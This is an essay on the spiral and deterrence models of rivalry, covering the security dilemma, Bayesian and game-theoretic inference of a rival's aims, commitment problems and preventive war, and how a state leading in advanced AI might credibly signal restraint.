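# Spiral and deterrence models of how states read a rival's technological leap

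## The two models and what would tell them apart

The spiral model and the deterrence model are accounts of how rivalries between states get worse, and they lead to opposite advice. In the spiral model, steps that a state takes for its own defence frighten a rival, which responds with similar steps, and both end up less secure. In the deterrence model, concessions or restraint persuade an expansionist rival that a state is weak, and the rival demands or builds more. The American political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted the two models in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), while American strategists were still arguing over whether Soviet leaders were frightened or ambitious.

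The choice between the two models becomes pressing when one side makes a technological leap, meaning a sudden, visible advance by a state or its firms that a rival thinks could shift military or economic power. Governments have faced such leaps in battleships and atomic bombs, and the United States and China now face them in artificial intelligence. A state that answers a leap with its own programme may frighten the leader into speeding up. If it does nothing, the leader may press its advantage. The leader, in turn, can push on or practise restraint, meaning a deliberate choice not to build, deploy or exploit a capability within reach. If it holds back, it has to guess how the rival will interpret that.

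### The security dilemma

The spiral model rests on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, whatever the first intended. The political scientist John Herz coined the term, and the historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) starts from groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group fears attack and acquires power to ward it off. That power makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, they keep accumulating power with no natural stopping point.

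Butterfield called the condition "Hobbesian fear", and in a 1951 book he argued that leaders and diplomats had no prospect of overcoming the suspicion that went with it. Herz disagreed, according to *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*, a 2008 article on Herz and the nuclear age. The disagreement matters because restraint and reassurance could work if leaders can learn to see themselves as a rival sees them.

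Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, explains why good intentions alone do not end the security dilemma. A state may be certain that a rival is peaceful today but cannot be sure it will stay peaceful, and it cannot credibly promise its own future conduct either. He also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up the chance to expand in return for safety, but technology, shifting power or their own demanding ideas of safety prevent the bargain. The Soviet bomb is one of his examples. He thinks Washington could have done more to calm Soviet fears of its nuclear monopoly, but that no reasonable effort would have persuaded Stalin to accept a world where only the capitalists knew how to build the weapon.

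Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma, and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. On this view, the leading state's restraint should seldom slow a rival, even one that doesn't want to expand.

### How each conflict feeds itself

The spiral model is easiest to see with two security seekers, states that arm only because they fear others. The first state builds a new capability to protect itself. Its leaders know they mean no harm and assume the rival knows it too. But the rival sees only the capability, fears it, and builds in reply. The first state's leaders overlook their own part in prompting this reply and take it for unprovoked hostility. They build more, and both sides see each new round as further evidence that the other is hostile. The remedy is conciliation, or at least a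 build-up that a frightened rival could recognise as defensive.

A key step in the spiral model is leaders' assumption that their innocence is obvious. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, observes that statesmen know how hard it is to read other governments, yet generally believe that their own intentions are clear, especially when they are peaceful. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) gives an example from the Korean War. As American troops moved towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of Chinese intervention because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain it.

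The deterrence model assumes a greedy state, one that wants to expand for reasons other than fear. It makes a demand and backs it with a threat. The other state thinks the demand reflects a limited grievance and concedes, expecting no more demands. The greedy state concludes that its threat worked and tries another. Eventually the conceding state decides to resist, but by then the greedy state doesn't believe its warnings and pushes further, triggering a war. In this model, the remedy is to stand firm early.

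Political scientist Stephen Van Evera identifies one mistake in the spiral model and two in the deterrence model in his MIT OpenCourseWare teaching paper, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. In the spiral model, a state expects punishment to improve the other's behaviour, but punishment makes it worse. In the deterrence model, a state misjudges the effect of its concessions, and its rival then misjudges that state's later threats. Van Evera added the label "deterrence model" himself, and notes that Jervis wrote only of "deterrence".

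Neither of the usual historical examples fits its model well. Writers usually illustrate the spiral model with Anglo-German relations before 1914, when each government could regard its own naval building as protection and the other's as a menace. They illustrate the deterrence model with the appeasement of Hitler, who took the Sudetenland with British and French consent in 1938 and invaded Poland a year later. Jervis thinks that war with Hitler would have come even without misperception, since both sides preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. He is also unsure that Britain misread Germany before 1914. Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, and his former superior Thomas Sanderson argued over German intentions at the time, and historians have still not settled which was right.

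The word "spiral" also covers several mechanisms, which Van Evera distinguishes in *Three Types of Spirals*. One is a tragedy that involves no misunderstanding. A state knows that its defences threaten a neighbour and expects a hostile answer, but goes ahead because it sees no other route to safety. The rest are blunders. Some leaders threaten others in the false belief that states usually give in to threats, as Van Evera says of Kaiser Wilhelm II, and they need to learn that states more often resist. Others harm an interest they didn't know the rival had, as the Americans did near the Yalu, and they need a more honest history of their own conduct and closer study of the rival. Van Evera would keep the name "spiral model" for the blunders, though he grants that the tragic kind is also self-reinforcing. Better intelligence and franker talks can correct a blunder but do little to prevent a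 tragedy.

### When threats work and when concessions do

Van Evera's paper sets out four possible situations, and the two models cover only two of them. People debating the models still tend to argue as if one or the other must be true of any given rival.

| | Threats improve the rival's behaviour | Threats make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Concessions improve it** | Either policy works | The spiral model applies |
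| **Concessions make it worse** | The deterrence model applies | Neither policy works |

An insecure greedy state, which wants to expand and is also afraid, could land in the bottom right-hand corner, because threats make it more afraid and concessions encourage it to expand. Charles Glaser later refined the models to include such mixed cases, and Andrew Kydd worked out what a rational rival would infer from a build-up. A state could also land there without being greedy. Jervis notes that some states are so insecure that no reasonable gesture can reassure them, and that conciliating such a state is as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor.

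The first of Van Evera's four conditions for telling which policy will work is the rival's aims. An aggressor usually knows it is one, assumes that everyone else knows too, and so reads any concession as weakness. But some aggressors, which he calls "neurotic Wilhelmine states", do not see themselves as aggressors because they forget each act of aggression as soon as they have committed it. Concessions may be safer with them.

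The legitimacy of the rival's claim matters in much the same way. Yielding to an illegitimate claim sets a wider precedent than yielding to a legitimate one, but a rival that sincerely believes in its illegitimate claim will see refusal as an injury. The rival's strength also matters, because a strong state is more likely than a weak one to think that its threats, rather than its arguments, won the concession. Finally, Van Evera asks whether gains accumulate. If a concession helps the rival take more, the rival may expand its aims to match its new means, and its "appetite will grow with the eating".

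A government rarely knows its rival's intentions when it has to act, so Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if it guesses wrong. Such policies should be firm enough to discourage an aggressor and reassuring enough to avoid setting off a spiral. He adds that neither decision-makers nor academics have fully worked out how to do this.

### What a technological leap changes

A technological leap comes with no demand, whereas Hitler asked for territory and the British could at least argue about whether he should have it. The capability arrives before outsiders know what the leading state intends, and quite possibly before its own government has decided. A rival's officials therefore have to judge what that state will want once it can do more, and an honest account of its present aims answers only part of that question. Van Evera's last condition is especially important here.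 If a lead in a technology helps its owner extend the lead, a rival that waits a year to learn the leading state's intentions could fall more than a year further behind.

The leap often comes from outside the state, perhaps from a company serving its customers, and the company's own government may have learned of it little sooner than foreign governments did. The rival must then decide whether to treat the company's work as the state's. Much depends on distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell defensive from offensive, or civilian from military, uses of a technology. A battleship has almost no civilian use, whereas an AI model that writes software for a bank may also find weaknesses in a rival's networks. Private ownership also makes restraint harder to interpret. A firm may delay a product because it ran short of money or found a fault, and such a delay is weak evidence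 of what its government wants.

A technological leap is also easier to notice than restraint, because a leap is conspicuous by definition and a decision not to exploit it may leave nothing to see. Jervis points out that people pay most attention to dramatic events, and threatening acts such as deploying new weapons tend to be dramatic. Cooperative acts can seem like nonevents. In 1988 he remarked that few decision-makers or analysts had commented on the absence of a Soviet strategic build-up over the previous few years. Officials who watch a rival's technology will therefore collect more evidence of threat than of restraint, even when both exist.

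### Beliefs and explanations

Historians and policy analysts use the models in two ways, and confusion follows when they shift from one to the other. The first use is to describe what officials believe. An official who thinks the rival is afraid reasons along the lines of the spiral model, while one who thinks it is greedy follows the deterrence model. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, found that the two camps in the Cold War debate disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted, and not really about international politics in general, values or methods.

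Such beliefs are hard to shift because decision-makers tend to fit new information into the images they already hold, especially when it is ambiguous. Even a correct judgment doesn't show that someone had an open mind. Churchill judged Hitler correctly, but Jervis denies that he weighed each Nazi action to see whether the appeasers' explanation might account for it better. Some beliefs rule out a spiral entirely. Richard Perle, an American assistant secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan, argued that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms. If the Russians were aggressive, it would need them, and if they were not, it would only have wasted money. This argument ignores the possibility that the build-up itself might make the Russians more dangerous.

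The second use is to explain what happened, and here an official's conviction is little help. A minister's statement that the rival understands only strength shows which model the minister holds, but not how the rival would have responded to restraint. A visible series of moves and counter-moves doesn't settle which model is right either. American and Japanese hostility mounted through the 1930s until the oil embargo and Pearl Harbor, yet Jervis rejects a spiral explanation because Japan was set on dominating China and the United States preferred war to allowing it. The escalation revealed a conflict that already existed. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, lists spirals and arms races among the ways misperception can lead to war, and spends much of the paper on how hard it is to identify a misperception and then show that it changed the outcome.

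It is also possible that neither model explains the case. In one of the competing accounts of the Cold War that Jervis reviews, factions in the Soviet leadership and parties in Washington did more to set each superpower's policy than anything the other side did. This account fits weapons and technology programmes well, since they can continue because scientists want to finish what they have begun or legislators want the contracts. Two such programmes running at the same time will look like a race to an outside observer, even though neither is mainly a response to the other.

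Telling these possibilities apart requires evidence that would differ depending on which is true. In his 1976 book, Jervis urged people who debate policy to ask what behaviour by the adversary would test their view. The SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of students' notes, reproduces the passage. For technological leaps, the answers to three questions provide most of the evidence needed.

One test is whether officials in the reacting state wrote of fear or of opportunity in their internal papers. Conduct alone seldom shows which motive was at work, since a state may take the same hostile step from fear of loss or hope of gain, so Jervis sends scholars to the archives. Even there, the motives can be hard to separate, because one can underlie the other and a single memorandum may record only one of them. On one reading, Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to press the Americans over West Berlin,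 which looks like opportunity. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to shore up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which looks like fear.

One way to tell the models apart is to check whether the rival slowed down or sped up when the leader held back. Slowing down favours the spiral model, while speeding up because it believed the leader had lost its nerve favours the deterrence model. No change suggests that the rival's programme had its own momentum, that the security dilemma was deep, or that the rival never noticed the restraint. Leaders seldom hold back, so there are few cases to examine. Where the leader did not hold back, we can only ask what the rival would have done if it had, and even complete records may not be enough to settle that.

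*Was the programme already under way before the leap?* If a government had already hired the staff and approved the budget, the rival's leap cannot have started the programme, even if officials later cited it as the reason. The leap may still have sped up the work, and comparing the programme's schedules from before and after the news would help show whether it did.

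## What a build-up or a pause reveals about a rival's aims

Officials responding to a rival's technological leap cannot read its internal papers, so they usually have to infer its aims from whether it builds or holds back. Political scientists have studied this problem formally since the 1970s, and much of their answer depends on how often a harmless state would have made the same choice.

### Weapons that give motives away

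In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the security dilemma is severe under some conditions and almost disappears under others. Much of the difference depends on the offence–defence balance and on whether defensive weapons and policies can be distinguished from offensive ones. The offence has the advantage when a state can destroy a rival's army and take its territory more easily than it can defend its own.

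The offence-defence balance affects arms races through the relative cost of attack and defence. If a state can offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of its own, each side can restore its security with a smaller addition than the one it is answering, and the build-up soon stops. The balance also affects when states attack. If striking first brings an advantage, two frightened states in a crisis may each attack for fear that the other will.

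Whether defensive arms can be told apart from offensive ones matters even more, because a state that can buy purely defensive arms can protect itself without threatening anyone. Security seekers can then recognise one another by what they buy, and an aggressor gives warning because it must build offensive weapons before it can attack. Jervis's nuclear example shows how a choice of weapons might reveal a motive. Land-based missiles could destroy cities in retaliation or hit the rival's missiles in a first strike, so a large stock of them was weak evidence of intent. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they could not help find other submarines. A state that relied on them and gave up research into hunting submarines would have shown that it did not plan to disarm its rival. Without that research, however, it could not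 be confident that its own submarines were safe.

Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds. In the worst, the offence has the advantage and weapons look alike whatever their purpose, so states seeking security buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to use them early. Europe before 1914 came close to this. If weapons look alike but the defence has the advantage, states still alarm one another, but each can be fairly safe with no more arms than its rival. Jervis thought most periods of history were like this. If weapons are distinguishable but the offence has the advantage, a peaceful state can arm differently from an aggressor and will get some warning of an attack, although the attack may still succeed. The safest world combines distinguishable weapons with a defensive advantage. Jervis believed Europe would have been in this world in the first decade of the twentieth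 century if its leaders had understood the technology they already had, but they thought attack was easier than it was. This kind of error is even easier to make with a new technology, because nobody has yet fought with it.

Governments have found it hard to agree on which weapons are offensive. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that practical people could still recognise the clear cases even if the distinction was blurred. But weapons that seem clearly defensive can also support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, adds that a state seeking only security may want offensive arms, for instance to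 retake territory lost early in a war or to keep a promise to defend an ally. He also cites a paper in which the political scientist James Fearon argued that the frequency of war over long historical periods contradicts what the offence–defence balance would predict.

Officials draw conclusions from the quantity of arms as well as the type. In January 1939, Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what it could want more arms for. Japan's spokesman at the 1930 London naval conference had reasoned the same way about the United States, which wanted to limit Japan to 60 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength when Japan asked for 70. He thought the Japanese public would see American insistence on the extra ten per cent as a wish to keep open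 the possibility of attack. Such inferences depend on how accurately the observer estimates what the other side needs to feel safe, and Jervis warns that states underestimate how much they menace others.

### Greed and insecurity

In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) distinguished whether a rival is greedy from whether it is insecure, which the spiral and deterrence models conflate. He chose the word "greedy" because "expansionist" could describe both a state that wants territory for its own sake and one that wants it for safety. A state with no greed may still start a war if it thinks its security requires one.

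The spiral model describes a rival that is insecure but not greedy. The deterrence model describes one that is greedy and secure. It also assumes that this rival knows the defender has no aggressive aims toward it, sees concessions as weakness, and expects a defender that retreats on one issue to retreat on others. Glaser points out that deterrence theory in general requires none of this. Someone can therefore favour deterring a rival without accepting the deterrence model's picture of how that rival thinks.

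An insecure greedy state fits neither model, because threats frighten it and concessions encourage it. According to Glaser, frightened states are more likely to go to war because they compromise less in disputes, use more confrontational tactics in crises and have stronger incentives to attack before their position worsens.

Glaser's policy advice follows from this classification. The standard prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, which *Fear factor* (Glaser, 2024) takes to include strengthening military advantages, communicating resolve and weakening the rival economically and politically. For a state that is insecure but not greedy, the aim is to reduce its fear, usually by favouring defensive forces or arms control over offensive doctrines. A state that is both greedy and insecure calls for enough strength to deter it, in a form that frightens it as little as possible. A rival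 that is neither needs little deterrence or reassurance. The advice for insecure greedy states can match Jervis's advice to governments that do not know which model applies, but it is practical only if the technology comes in a form that protects without threatening.

How a rival interprets a build-up also depends on whether the state had an alternative. Glaser distinguishes offensive forces that a state needs to protect itself from "optional" ones, and expects a careful rival to judge the optional ones more harshly. Even optional forces are ambiguous, since a government may build them to trade away in arms talks or because of pressure at home.

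### How a build-up raises suspicion without bias

Jervis thought that when states cannot infer motives from weapons, they tend to assume the worst. Glaser objected in 1997 that this is a logical mistake, because a build-up that reveals nothing should not change a rational observer's beliefs. Suspicion can grow without a psychological error only if the build-up carries some information.

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) presents a game between two states. Each is randomly assigned to be greedy or security-seeking, and knows only its own type. Each then privately gathers intelligence about the other's type, which is right more often than wrong. A state becomes fearful if its intelligence suggests that the other is greedy, and trusting if it suggests that the other seeks security. Each state is therefore uncertain about both what the other wants and how much the other fears it.

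The game has two rounds. In the first, the states can build arms and can attack. In the second, they can only choose whether to attack, because new arms would be useless with no later war to fight. Striking first gives a state an advantage. Without that advantage, two security seekers would be in no danger of fighting.

Kydd looks for equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which neither state would gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the equilibrium that represents the spiral, every state builds except trusting security seekers. Greedy states build because they may want to attack, and fearful security seekers build because they expect an attack. An observer who sees a build-up can rule out a trusting security seeker, which makes greed more likely. Two fearful security seekers will therefore each build, grow more suspicious of each other and perhaps fight, although neither has reasoned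 badly. Two trusting security seekers will hold back and recognise each other by that restraint.

The result depends on uncertainty about whether the builder is afraid. If everyone knew that a state was frightened, its build-up would be expected and would be no reason to think it greedy. Jervis focused on leaders so sure of their own innocence that they assume the rival feels safe. Glaser notes that a spiral can start even when the observer thinks only that the builder might have felt safe. This affects the remedy, because leaders may overcome a bias by learning to see themselves as a rival sees them, but only better evidence will remove a suspicion that follows correctly from the evidence they have.

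### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large the effect can be. Take some invented figures. Officials put the chance that a rival is greedy at 0.30. They think that a greedy state would build a certain capability with probability 0.9 and a security seeker with probability 0.6. If the rival builds, their new estimate is:

P(greedy, given a build-up) = (0.30 × 0.9) ÷ (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.39

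The top of the fraction is the chance that the rival is greedy and builds, and the bottom is the chance that it builds, whatever its type. If the rival pauses, the same calculation puts the chance that it is greedy at 0.03 ÷ 0.31, or about 0.10.

Suppose the technology is so useful that security seekers would build it with probability 0.85, perhaps because their industries want it as much as their armies do. The estimate is then 0.27 ÷ 0.865, or about 0.31, after a build-up and 0.03 ÷ 0.135, or about 0.22, after a pause.

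| Estimated chance that the rival is greedy | Security seekers build with probability 0.6 | Security seekers build with probability 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After a build-up | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| After a pause | 0.10 | 0.22 |

When a technology is so useful that nearly every state would build it, an observer learns almost nothing about a rival's motives from a build-up. A pause is still somewhat reassuring, but less so than in the original case, because security seekers now pause nearly as rarely as greedy states do. There, three independent build-ups would raise the estimated probability that the rival is greedy past one half. With the more useful technology it would take fifteen, and successive steps in a single programme are seldom independent. In these terms, a weapon is distinguishable when greedy states are much more likely than security seekers to build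 it.

The same arithmetic shows why Kydd needed his second layer of uncertainty. Suppose the original figure of 0.6 is the average for two equally common kinds of security seeker, fearful ones who build with probability 0.9 and trusting ones who build with probability 0.3. Officials who are certain that the rival trusts them will use 0.3, and a build-up will raise their estimate of greed to 0.56. Colleagues who are certain that the rival is afraid will use 0.9, and their estimate will stay at 0.30. Both groups have seen the same build-up and calculated correctly, but they disagree about how threatening their own country looks.

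### When a pause can reassure

In another equilibrium of Kydd's game, fearful security seekers also refrain from building, and so reveal that they are not greedy. Kydd finds that weak states, and states that would suffer greatly from arms racing and war, are especially likely to do this. In a technological leap, the state with the most to hold back is often the strong one, which may make such restraint less likely.

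A pause will persuade a rival only if it is a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would sacrifice too much by imitating it. Kydd argues that the sacrifice should be moderate. A greedy state will readily make a concession with no military value, so such a concession proves nothing, while a security seeker will not dare to make one that would expose it to defeat. Where a lead might prove decisive, almost any pause could carry that risk. A pause also reassures less if greedy states imitate it. In the original worked example, if they discover that pauses reassure others and begin to pause with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, a pause lowers the estimated probability that a state is greedy only to 0.24.

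Kydd (2005) finds in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* that even states that strongly mistrust each other can cooperate after costly gestures, provided that both really are trustworthy. Strong states can promote cooperation too, but only if they are relatively trustworthy. He argues that most of the mistrust in the early Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. If he is right, much of the growth in Western suspicion was sound inference, and more American reassurance would not have removed its cause.

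Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, show how cooperation can fail even between states that are certain of each other's motives but unsure whether military technology favours offence or defence. If offence has the advantage, each state does best to defect whatever the other does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If defence has the advantage, the game is a Stag Hunt, in which each state prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Each state receives its own slightly inaccurate reading of which game it is in.

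A state defects if its reading clearly favours the offence. A state whose reading is slightly more favourable to the defence knows that the other's may be a little worse than its own, so it defects too rather than risk cooperating alone. The same reasoning applies to each slightly more favourable reading, until no state cooperates. This happens even when both states are certain that the defence has the advantage and certain that the other knows it too. In the simplest versions, the argument requires that a state lose more by cooperating alone than it gains by returning the other's cooperation. Allowing the states to talk first often makes no difference. Acharya and Ramsay offer the endless chain of doubts as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions, not as a literal account of how they think. The model still closely resembles the aftermath of a technological leap, when both governments may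 be unsure whether the new technology will favour attack.

### Arming with no doubt about motives

In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) removed the uncertainty by modelling two equal states that know each other's preferences exactly. In every period, each state receives an income and chooses whether to spend part of it on one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other did and decides whether to attack. Arms never wear out. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender, so a higher *m* favours the defender. The winner permanently gains some of the loser's resources.

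If the states are patient enough and conquest is worth the cost of the weapons, both arm until neither could win by building one more unit while the other built none. If each has *a* units, this means *a* + 1 < *m* × *a*. They therefore stop at the smallest whole number greater than 1 ÷ (*m* − 1), which is one unit each when *m* is 3, two when *m* is 2, and three when *m* is 1.5. As *m* falls towards 1, the stable level rises without limit, and at 1 the race never ends.

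Fearon suggests treating the states as starting from a stable balance, which a shock such as a new offensive technology then upsets. A leap that cut *m* from 3 to 1.5 would make each state add two units to the one it already had. This would look like a spiral to an outsider, but neither state would have misread the other or become more suspicious. Stopping early would be dangerous, as in the deterrence model, because the other state would build once more and attack. They could not safely agree to stop early either, since a state whose partner cheated might not survive to retaliate. Agreements could still help by making a secret build-up harder, which would lower the level of arms at which both felt safe.

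*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) describes a feedback loop that can also occur when states know each other's territorial aims. A state that arms to deter has less left to enjoy in peacetime, which makes war relatively more attractive to it, so its rival has to arm more heavily to deter it. The loop does require some appetite for conquest. In the 2011 model, states stay unarmed if they place a low enough value on each other's territory and know this about each other.

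Fearon also pairs a greedy state with a security seeker, and the security seeker arms more. It needs weapons to deter an attack, whereas the greedy state has no reason to pay for an army it won't be able to use. In one numerical example, the race has an almost 99 per cent chance of ending peacefully with one unit for the security seeker and none for the greedy state. The Bayesian example assumed that greedy states build more often than security seekers, but in Fearon's example they build less often, so an observer who knew only which state had built should guess that it was the security seeker.

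Some of his other results are also counterintuitive. In certain cases, a greater offensive advantage or a greedier greedy state can reduce the risk of war. When defence is strong or the rival's appetite is small, the security seeker is more willing to risk leaving itself unarmed, and the greedy state may then attack. These results hold only over limited ranges, but they are a reason to be cautious about any general rule that links offensive technology to war.

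### What the models leave out

Kydd's textbook on the game-theoretic approach, *International Relations Theory*, defends theory on the grounds that people with confused or inconsistent ideas are unlikely to find solid answers in the evidence. Formal models are good at exposing such confusion. For instance, many people had doubted that rational states could spiral, and the models show that they could, though not that any particular pair of states did.

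*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, a 2025 survey of imperfect information and conflict, recounts an argument by Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in the years before 1914. Grey argued that each side took the other's arms purchases for hostile acts and that an intensifying arms race followed. Both Kydd's rational states and leaders with the biases Jervis describes would have behaved this way, so Grey's testimony cannot settle whether the suspicion was reasonable.

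The formula's probabilities are also hard to estimate when a technology is new. Officials can estimate how often security seekers build a familiar weapon by looking at who has built it before. A new technology has no such record, so the estimate will tend to reflect what officials already think of the rival. An official who believes that only an aggressor would want the technology will find every build-up alarming, and applying the formula will not correct the mistake.

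Most of these models also treat the state as a single decision-maker that builds because of what its rival might do. Glaser, an exception, argues that a defender's policy can change a rival's aims by strengthening one domestic faction against another. He cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who argues that contacts between Soviet civilian reformers and West European advocates of non-offensive defence influenced Mikhail Gorbachev's policy on conventional forces. If domestic momentum alone drives a programme, greedy states and security seekers are equally likely to build, so the estimate in the worked example should stay at 0.30.

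## When a leap might be decisive: preventive attack and promises of restraint

As Jervis pointed out, a state cannot credibly promise how it will behave in the future. This matters most when a technological leap is about to make that state much stronger, because its rival may then have a reason to attack first. The political scientist Robert Powell analysed the general problem in a 2006 article, *War as a Commitment Problem*. Two states may each know exactly how strong the other is and what it wants, yet still fight, because the one gaining strength cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain later.

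Some invented figures show how this happens. Two states must divide something worth 100. Today each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting it, so fighting now is worth 40 to either. Next year one of them will have a technology that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent. A war would then be worth nothing to the declining state, so the rising state could take almost everything without one. Both would gain if the rising state promised the other 45 permanently and kept its promise. But next year it would have no reason to keep it and the declining state could not enforce it, so the declining state does better to fight now. The rising state could prevent the war by handing over something worth more than 40 before the shift, if it could never take it back. The larger and faster the shift, the harder it is to find such a concession.

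A state that fears its rival is about to make a decisive leap may take preventive action, meaning an attack or sabotage meant to stop the rival from gaining an advantage it does not yet have. Neither model handles this case well. The frightened state may attack even if it judges its rival's present intentions correctly, so the reassurance that the spiral model recommends may fail. It may also want only safety, in which case the leading state's determination to press on provokes the attack instead of deterring it.

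### A game about a decisive lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this problem to advanced AI, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals and keep that position. The restraint they have in mind is choosing not to exploit the technology, rather than choosing not to build it.

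In their games, State A is on course for a decisive advantage and State B is its rival. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A moves first by choosing how costly a signal to send. B sees the signal and either starts a preventive war or waits. If B waits, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Each side loses *c* in a war. If A exploits its advantage, B loses *V_B*, which is larger than *c*. An aggressive A gains *V_D* from doing so, and a restrained A gains nothing. If A holds back, both sides get zero. Signaling carries a loss of *m* for A, and the games differ in when A incurs it. Patell and Guest take the four possibilities from the political scientist Kai Quek.

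| Signal | When A pays | Example | Can it show that A is restrained? | Can it hold an aggressive A back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that stakes its reputation | Only in a special case | Yes, if *m* is at least *V_D* |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No | No |
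| Reducible costs | At once, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds | Only in a special case | Yes, if *m* is at least *V_D* |

Sunk costs fail as signals of restraint because an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted. Suppose war costs 10 and the prize is worth 50 to an aggressive A. A restrained A will spend up to 10 on a signal that averts the war. An aggressive A would avert the same war and also get a chance at the prize, so it will spend up to 60 and can copy any signal a restrained A would be willing to send. In Kydd's account, costly signals deter greedy states, but here the greedy state is willing to spend more. The spending also doesn't change A's final decision, because the money is gone either way and exploiting the advantage still brings in 50. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

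Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change A's final decision about whether to keep its promise. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the value of the prize, even an aggressive A does better to hold back. Both types then send the same signal, B waits, and A keeps its promise. B never learns which type it faced, but it doesn't need to know. A penalty of this size would make the dispute between spiral and deterrence theorists over a rival's true motives much less important.

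In the table's special case, an aggressive state would rather fight at once than promise restraint. Patell and Guest get this result by assuming that an aggressive A also dreads leaving its advantage unused, since B might catch up. The dread must be at least as bad as the war, and the penalty must exceed the prize by at least the cost of the war, which means 60 in this example. Few states are likely to meet both conditions.

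### When good intentions may not last

So far A's character has been fixed, but governments change, and so do the people in them. An overwhelming advantage may itself tempt leaders who had never wanted one. Patell and Guest therefore suppose that a restrained A has a probability *p* of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage. If B waits, it loses *V_B* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is −*pV_B*. If it attacks, its payoff is −*c*. B therefore waits only if

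*pV_B* ≤ *c*, or equivalently *p* ≤ *c*/*V_B*

Suppose B would lose 10 from a war now and 100 from being overrun later. It does better to attack if the chance that A will turn aggressive and overrun it is above 10 per cent. At 15 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 15, so B would attack even if it knew that A was peaceful now. If A had a 3 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative risk would pass 10 per cent in the fourth year.

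The derivation assumes that a state that turns aggressive will exploit its lead. If the penalty for doing so already exceeded the prize, the state would not exploit its lead, and *p* would not matter. The condition therefore applies when the penalty is too small to outweigh the prize, or when the prize looks bigger to leaders as they get closer to it.

It also assumes that B is sure A will gain the advantage and that a preventive war will stop it. B is more patient when it is less sure. If B thinks there is only an even chance that A will gain the advantage, and only an even chance that an attack would prevent it, the limit rises from 10 to 40 per cent. Patell and Guest consider such uncertainty realistic, and it is their main reason for thinking that promises of restraint could be useful. A promise can leave some doubt and still work if it keeps the rival's fear below the level at which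 it would attack.

### Finding a large enough penalty

A decisive advantage would weaken most of the penalties that normally keep states to their word. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments punish broken promises in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need those dealings.

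Reducible costs depend less on what other people think. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked an adversary. It is hard to put enough at stake, because assets that look enormous today might be trivial to an economy that advanced AI had transformed. An aggressive America might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the adversary at the same time. If the host returned the assets on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to attack, but even a few years' delay might give the rival time to catch up.

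A more ambitious approach is to remove the option of attacking. American developers could build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities or refuse to use them against other countries. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would also need to check every advanced system it knew about and be confident that there were no others in secret data centres. Even then, it would have to worry about each system's successors and about ordinary scientific discoveries with military uses. Weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack would raise a similar problem, because their owner might fool the sensors into detecting an attack that hadn't happened.

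Some smaller measures are available now, such as giving Congress more say over first strikes and over secret weapons programmes that draw on AI. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for such weapons could lead an adversary to think the weapons are coming. They conclude that, without technical breakthroughs, these measures would probably not fully reassure rivals who were sure that the United States had a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

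### Deterring the leader by sabotage

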